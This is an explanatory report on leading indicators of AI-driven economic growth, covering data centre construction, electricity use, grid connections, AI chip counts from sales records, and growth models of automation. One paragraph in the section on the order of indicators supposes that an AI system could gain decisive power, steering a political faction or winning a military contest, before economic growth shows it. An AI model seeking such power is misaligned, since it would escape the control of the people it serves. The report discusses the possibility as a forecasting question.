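# Leading indicators of AI-driven growth: data centres, electricity, grids and AI chips

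## What a leading indicator is, and what counts as AI-driven growth

Leading indicators of AI-driven growth are measurements that could change before economic output does, if artificial intelligence (AI) began to make economies grow faster. Most of the candidates measure physical infrastructure. AI systems run on specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in large buildings full of computers, called data centres. Data centres need electricity and usually a grid connection. This infrastructure takes months or years to order and build, and it leaves records in sales reports, building permits, satellite images, electricity statistics and company accounts.

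Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, expects that by the early 2030s AI will outperform the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer. Mogensen and Stockton, who report her view in *Beyond benchmarks*, argue that if she is right and explosive growth follows, leading indicators would keep people from being surprised.

Explosive growth conventionally means world output growing by 30% a year or more, about ten times today's rate. World output takes a little over 23 years to double at today's rate of roughly 3% a year, and would take about two years and eight months at 30%. AI-driven growth is a much broader term for any growth in output that AI causes by doing work or research, so an extra half a percentage point a year would qualify.

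### Leading, coincident and lagging

The term "leading indicator" comes from the study of recessions. The *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* from the Conference Board, the research organisation that publishes the main US indexes, sorts economic series by when they turn. Leading indicators, such as new orders and housing permits, tend to change direction before the economy as a whole. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, move with the economy and in effect define its state. Lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, turn afterwards and help confirm that the economy did change direction.

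In housing, a lead arises because most places require a builder to get a permit before starting a house. Single-family houses completed in the United States in 2025 took an average of 1.4 months to go from permit to start and another 7.4 months to reach completion, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Single-Family Home Construction Time Declines in 2025* (2026). Permits therefore lead building activity, work on site coincides with it, and finished houses lag it.

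The lead varies even here. Houses built for sale took 7.4 months from permit to completion and houses that owners built for themselves took 14.3, so a shift in the mix of houses changes the lead even if no builder speeds up or slows down. The measured lead also depends on how statisticians count. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Length of Time* explains that its survey records only the month of each event, so a house with a permit and a start in the same month has a wait of zero months. A house where digging began before the final permit gets a negative wait.

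A good indicator of housing is not always a good indicator of the whole economy. In October 2026 US building permits were at their weakest since May 2020, while the coincident index was unchanged, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Falls In October Amid Fewer Building Permits* (2026). Yet the Conference Board had by then raised its growth forecast for the year to 2.3%, from 1.7% in May. Boursorama's *USA : les indicateurs avancés du Conference Board en repli en octobre* (2026) reports that it expected investment to increasingly lead the expansion as household demand slowed.

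### Inputs, construction and the work itself

Some of that investment is in AI, where growth in the industry's inputs, the investment spending counted in gross domestic product (GDP), and AI-driven growth are easily confused. A data centre campus might draw one gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, from a research institute that estimates AI computing from public records, puts the typical capital cost of such a site at about $30 billion. Building the site adds chips, buildings and megawatts to the AI industry's inputs. The spending also enters GDP as investment, less whatever the builders import. Both happen even if the computers never do anything useful. AI-driven growth begins only when the work that AI does on those computers raises what the economy produces, for instance because an engineering firm completes more designs with the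 same staff.

The construction effect is already noticeable. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. In its May release, The Conference Board (2026) also expected AI infrastructure, data centres and energy production to support growth. Neither is evidence of AI-driven growth, meaning growth from the work AI does. If all AI construction stopped tomorrow, the industry's inputs would stop growing and the boost to GDP from building would disappear, but any growth from AI's work could continue for a while because the installed machines would still be running.

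Sales of AI services are a closer but still ambiguous sign. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the revenue of the fastest-growing frontier AI company rose roughly tenfold a year between 2023 and mid-2026. Customers evidently find the services worth paying for. But if AI takes over work that employees used to do, and those employees produce less elsewhere, output rises by less than the sales. Cotra's yardstick, as Mogensen and Stockton quote her, is that "the ultimate real-world measure is actually just observed productivity". That is hard to dispute as a definition, but productivity data arrive late, at the end of a long chain of events.

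### From chip order to output

The chain has two parallel branches. In one, a chip designer orders silicon wafers and memory, and factories use them to make and deliver chips. In the other, a developer finds land, asks a utility for a grid connection and builds a data centre. The branches meet when the data centre is energised, meaning it has live power and working equipment. Its owner or tenant then uses the computing to develop AI models or run them for paying customers. If the AI work makes those customers more productive, the national accounts eventually show more output.

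Chip orders are the least documented part. Fabrication and packaging take months, so orders must precede deliveries by at least that long. A typical lead time is hard to give because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, chip companies do not consistently disclose even their exact sales. Epoch AI assumes one quarter between sale and deployment to simplify its model, but a chip can wait longer if the data centre is not ready.

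Buildings take longer, and their timing varies far more. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell in most US markets, and cites the property firm JLL for an average national wait of four years for power. Large AI sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's satellite and permit data. Epoch notes that some companies date operation from the first power draw and others from the day the computers come online. For its own estimates, it allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

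A data centre can be built in one year even where the wait for grid power is four, because developers may apply to the utility long before they break ground, and some do not wait for the grid at all. Elon Musk's company xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, which Ostrovsky cites to show how quickly gas turbines can supply power. The company aimed to bring its later site, Colossus 2, to a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). A register of connection requests may therefore miss builders who bypass the grid, or show them late.

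Once a site has power, computing can begin almost at once. Running a model for a paying customer earns money immediately, but experiments and training earn it later, if at all. Experiments and training use a substantial amount of computing. In Epoch's estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, which Ostrovsky reproduces, final training runs took less than a quarter of each company's research computing, and most of the rest went to experiments and models that were never released.

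The last link, from AI work sold to measured output, has no settled delay. Firms have to learn where AI helps, and buying it doesn't guarantee a benefit. Mogensen and Stockton recount that METR's 2025 trial found AI slowed experienced programmers down, while a more recent trial with weaker methods suggested a speed-up. Output figures also take time to publish. The Conference Board's monthly coincident index takes about three weeks, and the first estimate of US GDP comes out about a month after each quarter ends.

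| Stage | Typical delay to the next stage | Which quantity observes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer and memory orders | Several months at least, to chip delivery | None of the four directly |
| Chip delivery | One quarter to deployment, as Epoch AI assumes | AI chips |
| Grid connection request | Four years to power, US average in Lovely | Grid |
| Construction | Just over 1 to 3.6 years to operation, in GlobeSt | Data centres |
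| Energised data centre | Close to none | Data centres, electricity |
| Computing used | None for paid use; uncertain for research and training | Electricity |
| AI work sold | Unsettled, possibly years | None of the four; company accounts |
| Measured output | Weeks to months until publication | None of the four; national accounts |

Chips and buildings proceed in parallel, so the slower of the two determines the date, and adding up the delays would give the wrong answer. On the average wait, a grid request from late 2026 points to power in late 2030, while a chip delivered at the same time points to computing in early 2027. Grid requests give earlier notice but are less reliable, because an application is a much smaller commitment than a purchase.

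### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Electricity figures measure either capacity or energy. Capacity, in gigawatts (GW), is the most power a site can draw at one moment, and energy, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the electricity it uses over time. Capacity can refer to IT power, which is the draw of the computing equipment alone, or to facility power, which also includes cooling, conversion losses and lighting. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical PUE of about 1.3.

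Epoch AI's *AI data centers* adds that average consumption typically runs at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. For a site with 1 GW of facility power, a PUE of 1.3 and an average load of 70%:

IT power = 1 GW ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77 GW

Energy per year = 1 GW × 0.70 × 8,760 hours ≈ 6,130 GWh ≈ 6.1 TWh

The site would use 5.3 TWh a year at 60% load and 7.0 TWh at 80%. Treating the same "1 GW" as IT power and assuming full load all year gives 11.4 TWh, nearly twice as much. Popular comparisons with homes are also imprecise. Epoch equates 1 GW with around a million US homes, but at the 29 kilowatt-hours a day that Ostrovsky gives for an average household, the site in this example uses as much as about 580,000 homes.

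Peak PUE compares capacities, so it is the one to use for converting gigawatts. Average PUE compares energy over a period and is usually a little lower, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence for a site.

Assumptions like these help explain why reputable estimates of data centres' energy use differ. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* compares figures from S&P and the International Energy Agency. S&P starts from installed capacity and assumes a rate of use, while the International Energy Agency tries to estimate consumption more directly. The S&P figures are much higher, apparently in part because of this difference in method. They also include cryptocurrency mining.

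### Why a steady exponential is not an acceleration

The number of chips sold in a quarter is a flow, and the number installed by the end of it is a stock. If sales levelled off, the stock would keep rising for years, so the flow shows a slowdown earlier. When sales grow fast, most of the stock is also very new. If sales double every year, three quarters of all the chips ever sold were sold in the last two years.

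In this report, acceleration means that the proportional growth rate itself rises, so the doubling time shortens. A quantity that doubles every ten months goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. Each addition is larger than the last, so the curve gets steeper on an ordinary chart, but the proportional growth rate stays constant and the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

By this standard, some of the most striking figures about AI describe steady growth. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. (Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit arithmetic rate.) Computing capacity has grown faster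 mostly because newer chips do more computing per watt. The two rates describe different quantities, so the difference between them does not show that growth is speeding up.

Total output can accelerate even if AI grows at a constant rate. Suppose AI's work made up 0.1% of the economy and doubled each year. It would add about 0.1 percentage points to economic growth in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third. A straight line on the logarithmic chart of chip sales therefore shows that the build-out is growing at a constant rate, but it is only weak evidence that economic growth won't accelerate.

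### Three tests for every series

*An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators* (Moore and Shiskin, 1967) scored 122 US series on six criteria: economic significance, statistical adequacy, conformity to past cycles, consistent timing, smoothness and prompt publication. For AI-driven growth, three questions cover most of these criteria.

A series should be judged by how much of its lead remains after publication. Moore and Shiskin thought a series published five or six months late was of little use for spotting a turn, and The Conference Board rejects every quarterly series as too slow. Rejecting all quarterly series would be too strict here, because a quarter's delay ruins a six-month lead but does little harm to a two-year lead.

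Mazzi and Ozyildirim's *Handbook on Cyclical Composite Indicators for Business Cycle Analysis* (2017) describes a constant trade-off between speed and accuracy. For a fast-growing quantity, it helps to express measurement error as months of growth. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. For a quantity that doubles every ten months, a factor of 1.4 equals about five months of growth. An error factor that stays the same from year to year doesn't affect the growth rate, but one that changes over time, for instance because a database covers more sites each quarter, can be mistaken for growth.

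A leading indicator can move for reasons other than AI-driven growth. Even established indicators give false alarms. A common rule of thumb treats three straight monthly declines in the US leading index as a recession warning, but of the thirteen such runs that The Conference Board lists between 1959 and 2000, four were not followed by a recession within a year. Data centre announcements may be even less reliable. SynMax, which sells construction tracking and so has a commercial interest in the result, counted nearly 600 projects totalling over 30 GW that claimed a 2026 opening, and estimated that about 200, totalling around 10 GW, were likely to make it. Even a data centre that opens on time and full of chips may have been built because investors overestimated what AI would earn.

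The third test is the hardest to apply. Moore and Shiskin could check each series against decades of recessions, but no economy has yet gone through an AI-driven acceleration. The case for any of these indicators therefore rests mainly on economic significance, the criterion Moore and Shiskin called indispensable. Here, that means having a sound reason to expect the quantity to move first.

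## What growth models predict would move first

Growth economists watch machines because an economy can make more of them quickly. It can put part of this year's output into computers, factories and power stations, but it can't turn output into a larger workforce within a few years. Economists use models of AI and growth to study what would happen if machines could also do the work that people do.

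### From diminishing returns to growth without workers

Suppose an economy makes its output Y from capital K (machines, buildings and software) and labour L:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here A is technology, and α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, about one third. If capital doubles while labour stays fixed, output rises by only 26%, because the same number of people have to run twice the equipment.

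People save a share s of output and invest it, while a share d of the capital wears out each year. Capital therefore grows at:

(s × Y/K) − d

As capital accumulates, output per unit of capital (Y/K) falls until new investment only replaces what wears out. With a fixed workforce, output then grows only if technology improves. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) puts that improvement at about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

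Now suppose machines can do any job. The simplest version in the review is:

Y = AK + BL

A is now what a unit of capital produces in a year by itself, and B is what a worker produces. Once there is enough capital, labour's part is too small to matter and Y ≈ AK, which economists call the AK model. Output per unit of capital is then A, however much capital there is, so growth stays at sA − d instead of fading.

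If each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year, people invest a quarter of output, and 5% of machinery wears out each year, then output grows by 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 7.5% a year. It doubles about every ten years without new inventions or extra workers. If machines also improve technology, so that each dollar of machinery produces more over time, growth speeds up. When output per dollar of machinery rises 3% a year, output growth starts at 10.5% and passes 30% after about 32 years. When it rises 10% a year, output growth passes 30% in a little over seven years.

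Machines don't have to replace workers perfectly for this to happen, but the elasticity of substitution must be above one. The elasticity measures how readily firms swap labour for capital. At 1.25, a 1% rise in the cost of labour relative to capital leads them to use 1.25% more capital per worker. Capital can eventually drive growth by itself if the elasticity is above one, but below one the scarcer input limits growth. Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as placing today's economies at or below one.

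Land and minerals could still slow growth, because nobody can manufacture more of them. In the model version with a fixed natural resource, long-run growth equals the rate of technological improvement divided by the income share of inputs that cannot be accumulated. Labour and land together account for about two thirds of income today, so 1% technological improvement gives 1.5% growth. If land were the only such input, with a 5% share, the same improvement would give 20% growth.

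In these equations, a machine starts producing as soon as it is bought, so capital and output accelerate together. Chip orders and grid requests are useful as leading indicators because construction takes time, a delay the basic model leaves out.

Capital does pull ahead in one special case, where machines can build machines without people but haircuts, care and other consumer services still need workers. In the example above, the stock of machines would then grow 7.5% a year and consumption only 2.5%. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on a particular form of the equations, but it is still the clearest theoretical reason to watch machine-making industries separately. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* does so by following each dollar spent on an industry's goods down the supply chain and calculating how much ends up with capital.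 If that share reached 100%, machines would be reproducing themselves without paid human work.

### If research comes first

AI might automate research long before it automates factories and services. In the standard model of research, technology improves at a rate proportional to:

A^(−β) × L^λ

Here L is the number of researchers, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. In the best-known estimate for the whole economy, λ/β is about one third. At that value, research can't sustain growth unless the population grows, and automating research alone doesn't make growth explosive. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if the population grows 1% a year, such automation raises long-run technological growth from a third of a percent to half a percent a year.

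Change could still be rapid on the way to that modest outcome. They estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips installed by early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity had been doubling about every ten months for six years. Total research effort could therefore rise very fast for a while, and the researchers might invent a way to automate everything else.

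The outcome also depends heavily on the field. The ratio λ/β may be around 5 for semiconductors, and for AI software it may exceed 1, the threshold above which automated research can become self-reinforcing. Those estimates ignore help from other fields, and the need for real-world experience may limit progress however many virtual researchers are added. A takeoff led by research could therefore show almost no sign beforehand. Trammell and Korinek write that "the theory itself predicts minimal advance warning in conventional economic indicators."

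### Digital workers and their bottlenecks

Erdil and Besiroglu (*Explosive growth from AI automation*, 2023) think explosive growth is more likely, mainly because they consider AI that automates production and research together. They measure the 30% threshold from the previous peak in annual world output, so a rebound from a crash doesn't count. Using similar estimates of how hard research is, they find that growth keeps accelerating if doubling all the inputs that people can accumulate raises output by at least 60% (a returns-to-scale exponent of 0.68). Economists usually expect doubling every physical input to raise output by 100%, well above the 60% required.

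Their second argument needs no new technology. They priced a digital worker by assuming it needs as much computing as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second. That much computing cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, including electricity. Their model then reaches 30% growth if people save at least 20% of output, which is an ordinary rate. But the brain estimate is very uncertain. If a digital worker needs ten times as much computing, it costs $150,000 and the model would require people to save everything they produce. They expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years. On this view, the cost of computing relative to wages is itself an early indicator. The calculation leaves out robot bodies, which many jobs would need.

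They also weigh nine objections. Two of the more serious concern bottlenecks, and they give each a 10–33% chance of preventing explosive growth.

Something other than labour could run short. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and in that time one new bottleneck, slow population growth, has appeared. Extrapolating from this very small sample gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold, an estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu lower after looking at particular resources. Built-up land, for example, covers about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million habitable square kilometres. At 30% growth a year, with no improvement in how people use land, filling the rest would take about 16 years, so a shortage of land would end explosive growth but not prevent it from starting.

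The speed of construction seems a more immediate constraint. China's economy sustained growth of around 10% a year, with occasional years of around 15%. Explosive growth would be about twice as fast as in those best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help achieve that. They may be right, but such growth would be unprecedented, and a persistent shortage of electrical transformers or builders would be evidence against their view.

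The other objection is that automation could be slow. Suppose the tasks in an economy are strong complements (an elasticity of one third) and firms automate one percentage point of today's tasks every year, with machines doing the automated ones in practically unlimited quantity. Their formula for the effect of partial automation then gives the following path:

| Share of tasks still done by people | Growth from automating the next percentage point |
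|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 5% | 40% |

Growth passes 30% only when about 6% of the tasks are left, after more than ninety years of steady automation. Each task still done by humans limits how much the automated tasks can add to output, and automating the last few removes that limit. This is the case in which explosive growth arrives latest and output gives the least proportionate warning of it. Chips and data centres could multiply for decades while economic growth stayed within a normal range.

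Erdil and Besiroglu judged explosive growth about as likely as not this century if human-level AI arrives. They were not more confident because the models are extrapolated far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### Nordhaus's six signs

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, tried to turn the theory into a checklist in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), which defines a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. His model combines ordinary labour with rapidly improving "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar assets. In one simulation, the workforce is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth stays moderate for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years.

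He derived six signs that such an economy should show:

1. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds one. Everything else depends on this. If it is lower, improvements in computing eventually stop mattering, because labour limits output.
2. Productivity growth rises, because the fastest-improving input contributes a larger and larger part of output. This is the central prediction but a poor diagnosis, since productivity could rise for other reasons.
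3. Capital takes a growing share of income. Cheap machines take over so much work that total spending on them rises even as each one's services get cheaper.
4. Capital grows faster than output, and increasingly so. Information capital both improves quickly and becomes a larger part of the total.
5. Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital, approaching 100% near the singularity.
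6. Productivity rises in industries outside information technology. If statisticians miss some of the improvement in computers, it should reappear as unexplained productivity growth in the industries that use them.

The fourth sign is disputed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves it out of its tracker because each unit of capital should eventually produce more output, which would make the ratio of capital to output fall. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a unit of capital. In the AK model, K/Y equals 1/A, so the ratio falls as technology (A) improves. If statisticians instead count a computer as two when its quality doubles, capital grows faster than output at first, but the ratio then levels off rather than continuing to accelerate.

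Of the six, information capital's share of all capital should move earliest, since a company has to buy computers before it can produce anything with them. Capital's share of income might also provide a long warning. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth crosses 20% a year around the time capital's share passes 80%, which he estimated was about a century away, using data to the mid-2010s. But his simulation assumes an elasticity above one from the start. If AI suddenly pushed the elasticity above one, by learning to do work that machines could previously only assist, capital's share would start rising only then, and its earlier smooth trend would be a poor guide.

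### Machines that build machines

Nordhaus treats capital as an abstract quantity. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe what that capital might consist of. They call the note rough, and several of its numbers are guesses, but it is unusually specific about physical production.

They expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by using cameras and microphones to advise each worker in real time. Better individual work might double output, better-run organisations might triple it, and people moving from office work to manual work might double it again. They round the combined effect to about tenfold. In the second stage, AI-controlled robots replace manual workers and build more robots and factories. They expect nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble things, to be the third stage because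 small objects can replicate faster.

The most useful figure to track is how long the number of robots takes to double. The last doubling took six years. In their main text, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots that can build more of themselves would at first double in about a year, though their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years".

Their preferred method compares a factory's annual output with the value of its equipment. US manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has billions, evidently a slip). If all the output became new capital, replacing the whole stock would take about two years. They expect better management by AI to shorten that time.

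That ratio, about 0.48, is the A in the AK model. The estimate therefore assumes that factories reinvest everything they produce. At the 25% saving rate and 5% depreciation used earlier, the same factories would grow about 7% a year. A one-year doubling is possible in this framework only if owners, or governments in a race, put almost everything into expansion.

A second calculation starts from a robot's earnings. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and a robot that worked day and night with the skill of a very good worker might do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months if mass production didn't also require new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. Including that expense raises the estimate to a year or two, and removing the cost of human planning and design lowers it to about one year.

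Robots should also get easier to make with experience. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. If this continued forever, all the doublings together would take six years, but physical limits would intervene first. If the first doubling takes two years and the growth rate doubles only after every five, the total is 20 years. They take days or weeks as a lower bound on the doubling time, based on how fast fruit flies and rats reproduce.

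By the time of the note, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Matching the 165 million people in the US labour force would take almost eleven doublings, or about 11 years at one doubling a year and more than 60 years at the recent pace for robots in general. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each went through a period of doubling about every two years, so robot production could accelerate considerably without becoming self-sustaining. But it could hardly become self-sustaining without years of visible growth in shipments, unless AI finds a quicker route, such as early nanotechnology.

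Davidson and Hadshar expect software to accelerate before any of this begins. Mental work, especially AI research, covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, leaves more data to learn from and avoids the friction of the physical world. Feedback is also quicker, with AI algorithms doubling in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years. Their first physical stage needs no robots, so the productivity of factories and building sites could rise sharply with existing equipment before any boom in robot orders.

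### How much energy would explosive growth need?

Running more factories and computers takes energy, so energy use is a natural check on claims of very fast growth. If output grows at rate g and energy per unit of output falls at rate e:

growth of energy use = (1 + g) × (1 − e) − 1

With output growing 30% a year and energy per unit of output falling 2%, this gives 1.30 × 0.98 − 1, or 27.4%. Energy use would double in less than three years. The result is not very sensitive to moderate improvements in efficiency:

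| Annual fall in energy per unit of output | Growth of energy use if output grows 30% | Doubling time of energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 2% | 27.4% | 2.9 years |
| 5% | 23.5% | 3.3 years |
| 10% | 17% | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 4% | 18 years |
| 23.1% | 0% | None |

Energy use would stop rising if the energy needed per unit of output fell by 23.1% a year, enough to cancel out all the growth in output. Computing has long improved faster than that. Nordhaus estimates that the energy needed for one calculation fell by a factor of about ten trillion between ENIAC in the 1940s and the desktop computers of the 2010s, or roughly 35% a year. But for the whole economy to follow, services that improve like computing would have to make up most of what people buy. Food, housing and transport require physical work, and no comparable improvement is in sight for heating a house or making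 steel. That is a good reason to expect energy use to rise in any growth explosion that includes physical production, but a weaker one if most of the growth is in digital services.

Energy use is much less informative about small accelerations. If energy per unit of output falls 2% a year, 3% economic growth raises energy use by 0.9%. Growth of 3.5% raises it by 1.4%, and a cold winter could easily hide the difference. Energy use might also rise before output, while firms are producing steel and cement and equipping data centres that have few customers.

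### The dispute over order

Davidson and Hadshar argue that a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, whereas millions of robots take years to build. But the copies need chips, which also have to be built. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Chips, data centres and power supplies are expected to move first because AI can't do much of the economy's work until they exist, however capable it is.

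The argument is strong for production and much weaker for research. Existing Nvidia chips might support 10 million virtual researchers, which would double the world's research workforce but equal only 6% of the US labour force. So research could accelerate on computers already installed, while replacing ordinary workers on a large scale would require building more. But Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that better software has roughly halved the computing needed for a given AI capability each year. If that continued, the same chips could do twice as much work a year later, and chip sales would understate the growth in AI labour.

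AI could also arguably gain decisive power before world output accelerates at all. Replacing millions of workers requires AI that costs less than their wages, and new capabilities tend to appear first in expensive systems. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for stacking shelves, but it might be enough to steer a political faction or win a military contest. As a loose analogy, European powers already ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, before industrialisation made world output grow noticeably faster. This argument shows only that it is uncertain whether decisive power or faster growth would come first. Data centres might still give some warning, since developing such a system could require a lot of computing, but no threshold in the economic data would mark the moment it became dangerous.

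Cotra would therefore track AI companies' productivity and how many decisions their staff have handed over to AI. If research accelerates first, both should change well before national statistics do. But outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

| View | Early indicators | Late indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Computing must be built first | Chip orders, grid requests, data centre construction | Productivity, capital's share of income |
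| AI research accelerates first | Productivity and delegated decisions inside AI companies | Robot production, energy use, world output |
| Physical production follows software | Factory productivity, then robot shipments | World energy use and output |
| Automation is gradual, with strong bottlenecks | Share of tasks automated, information capital | Output growth, most of it near the end |
| Decisive capabilities arrive first | Direct tests of AI systems, possibly large data centres | Nearly all economic statistics |

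## Counting AI chips from sales records

AI needs chips whether it automates factories or research first, but public figures on how many exist are fragmentary. Epoch AI estimates the number mainly from company accounts. This works because a handful of designers supply most of the world's AI chips, so a few sets of accounts cover most of the market.

### A common unit

A simple count of chips means little when one model does several times as much arithmetic as another. Epoch AI's unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), allows for this:

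H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is the Nvidia H100's rating. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Developers now widely use eight-bit numbers, a compact format, to run models, and the largest AI companies also use them to train models. "Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication. Data sheets often also list a "sparse" rate, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in a set pattern. The sparse rate is usually twice the dense rate, so confusing the two doubles the result.

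The conversion for one million of Nvidia's B200 chips, from the Blackwell generation that took over most of the company's sales in 2025, goes as follows:

1. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, from a semiconductor research firm, lists 9,000 trillion dense operations per second for 4-bit numbers.
2. The peak rate usually halves when the numbers are twice as long, which gives 4,500 trillion for 8-bit numbers.
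3. Dividing 4.5 × 10^15 by 1.979 × 10^15 gives 2.27 H100e per chip.
4. One million chips are therefore worth 2.27 million H100e.

Most Blackwell chips go into larger systems called GB200 and GB300, where Nvidia rates each chip about 10% higher. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a chip in a GB200 system as 2.53 H100e.

### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest between chip models using executives' comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. It estimates that an H100 or its successor, the H200, cost $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. Revenue of $10 billion from those two models would mean between 313,000 and 400,000 chips.

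Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on this method when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. If each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents, the two errors partly cancel, and the model's total is about 7% too low.

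Prices are the least reliable input. Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, while Epoch AI estimates $126 billion from the accounts, or about $30,000 a chip. Rounding and revenue from complete servers may each explain part of the gap. Epoch AI also found that its code had applied higher prices to 2024 and 2025 than it intended, which lowered the chip count.

Counting Google's chips, called TPUs, takes more steps. Google designs them and buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that completes the physical design and orders production. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year. Around 65% came from custom processors and the rest from networking chips. Analysts attribute some 90% of the processor revenue to Google, which leaves about $12 billion. Epoch then estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the production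 cost. At a 60% gross margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. For the TPU v7, introduced in late 2025, this method gives a price of about $12,000. One research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same revenue.

AMD's accounts combine sales of AI chips and ordinary server processors. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts from the company's statement that AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024. For 2025 it has to estimate the AI share of the combined sales, and its range for one quarter is 25–40%.

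For Huawei, Epoch weighs other analysts' counts rather than averaging them, and does little modelling of its own. SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2025, and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000. The US Commerce Department projected only 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch gave most weight to SemiAnalysis, because its work was the most detailed, and arrived at about 530,000 H100e.

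Amazon's figures are the least certain. It designs its own Trainium chips and rents them out through its cloud business, so Epoch can't divide a large chip seller's revenue by a price. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, mostly by inferring how many were in two large data centres and guessing what share of the total they held. A month later Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed number, a gap equal to nearly eight months of growth for a quantity that doubles every nine months. The error matters much less in the world total, because the 1.1 million overcounted chips would have equalled about 0.7 million H100e, under 4% of all the AI computing sold by the end of 2025.

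Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual chips run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The dataset leaves out the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI considers far less numerous than Google's and Amazon's. Smuggling hardly affects the total, since a smuggled chip still appears in its maker's revenue, but it makes any split by country less reliable. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

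### Growth has slowed since 2023

Epoch's first totals, released on 8 January 2026, came to more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that these chips would draw over 10 GW at full power, excluding the rest of the servers and cooling. Capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), and Nvidia accounted for over 60% of it, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026).

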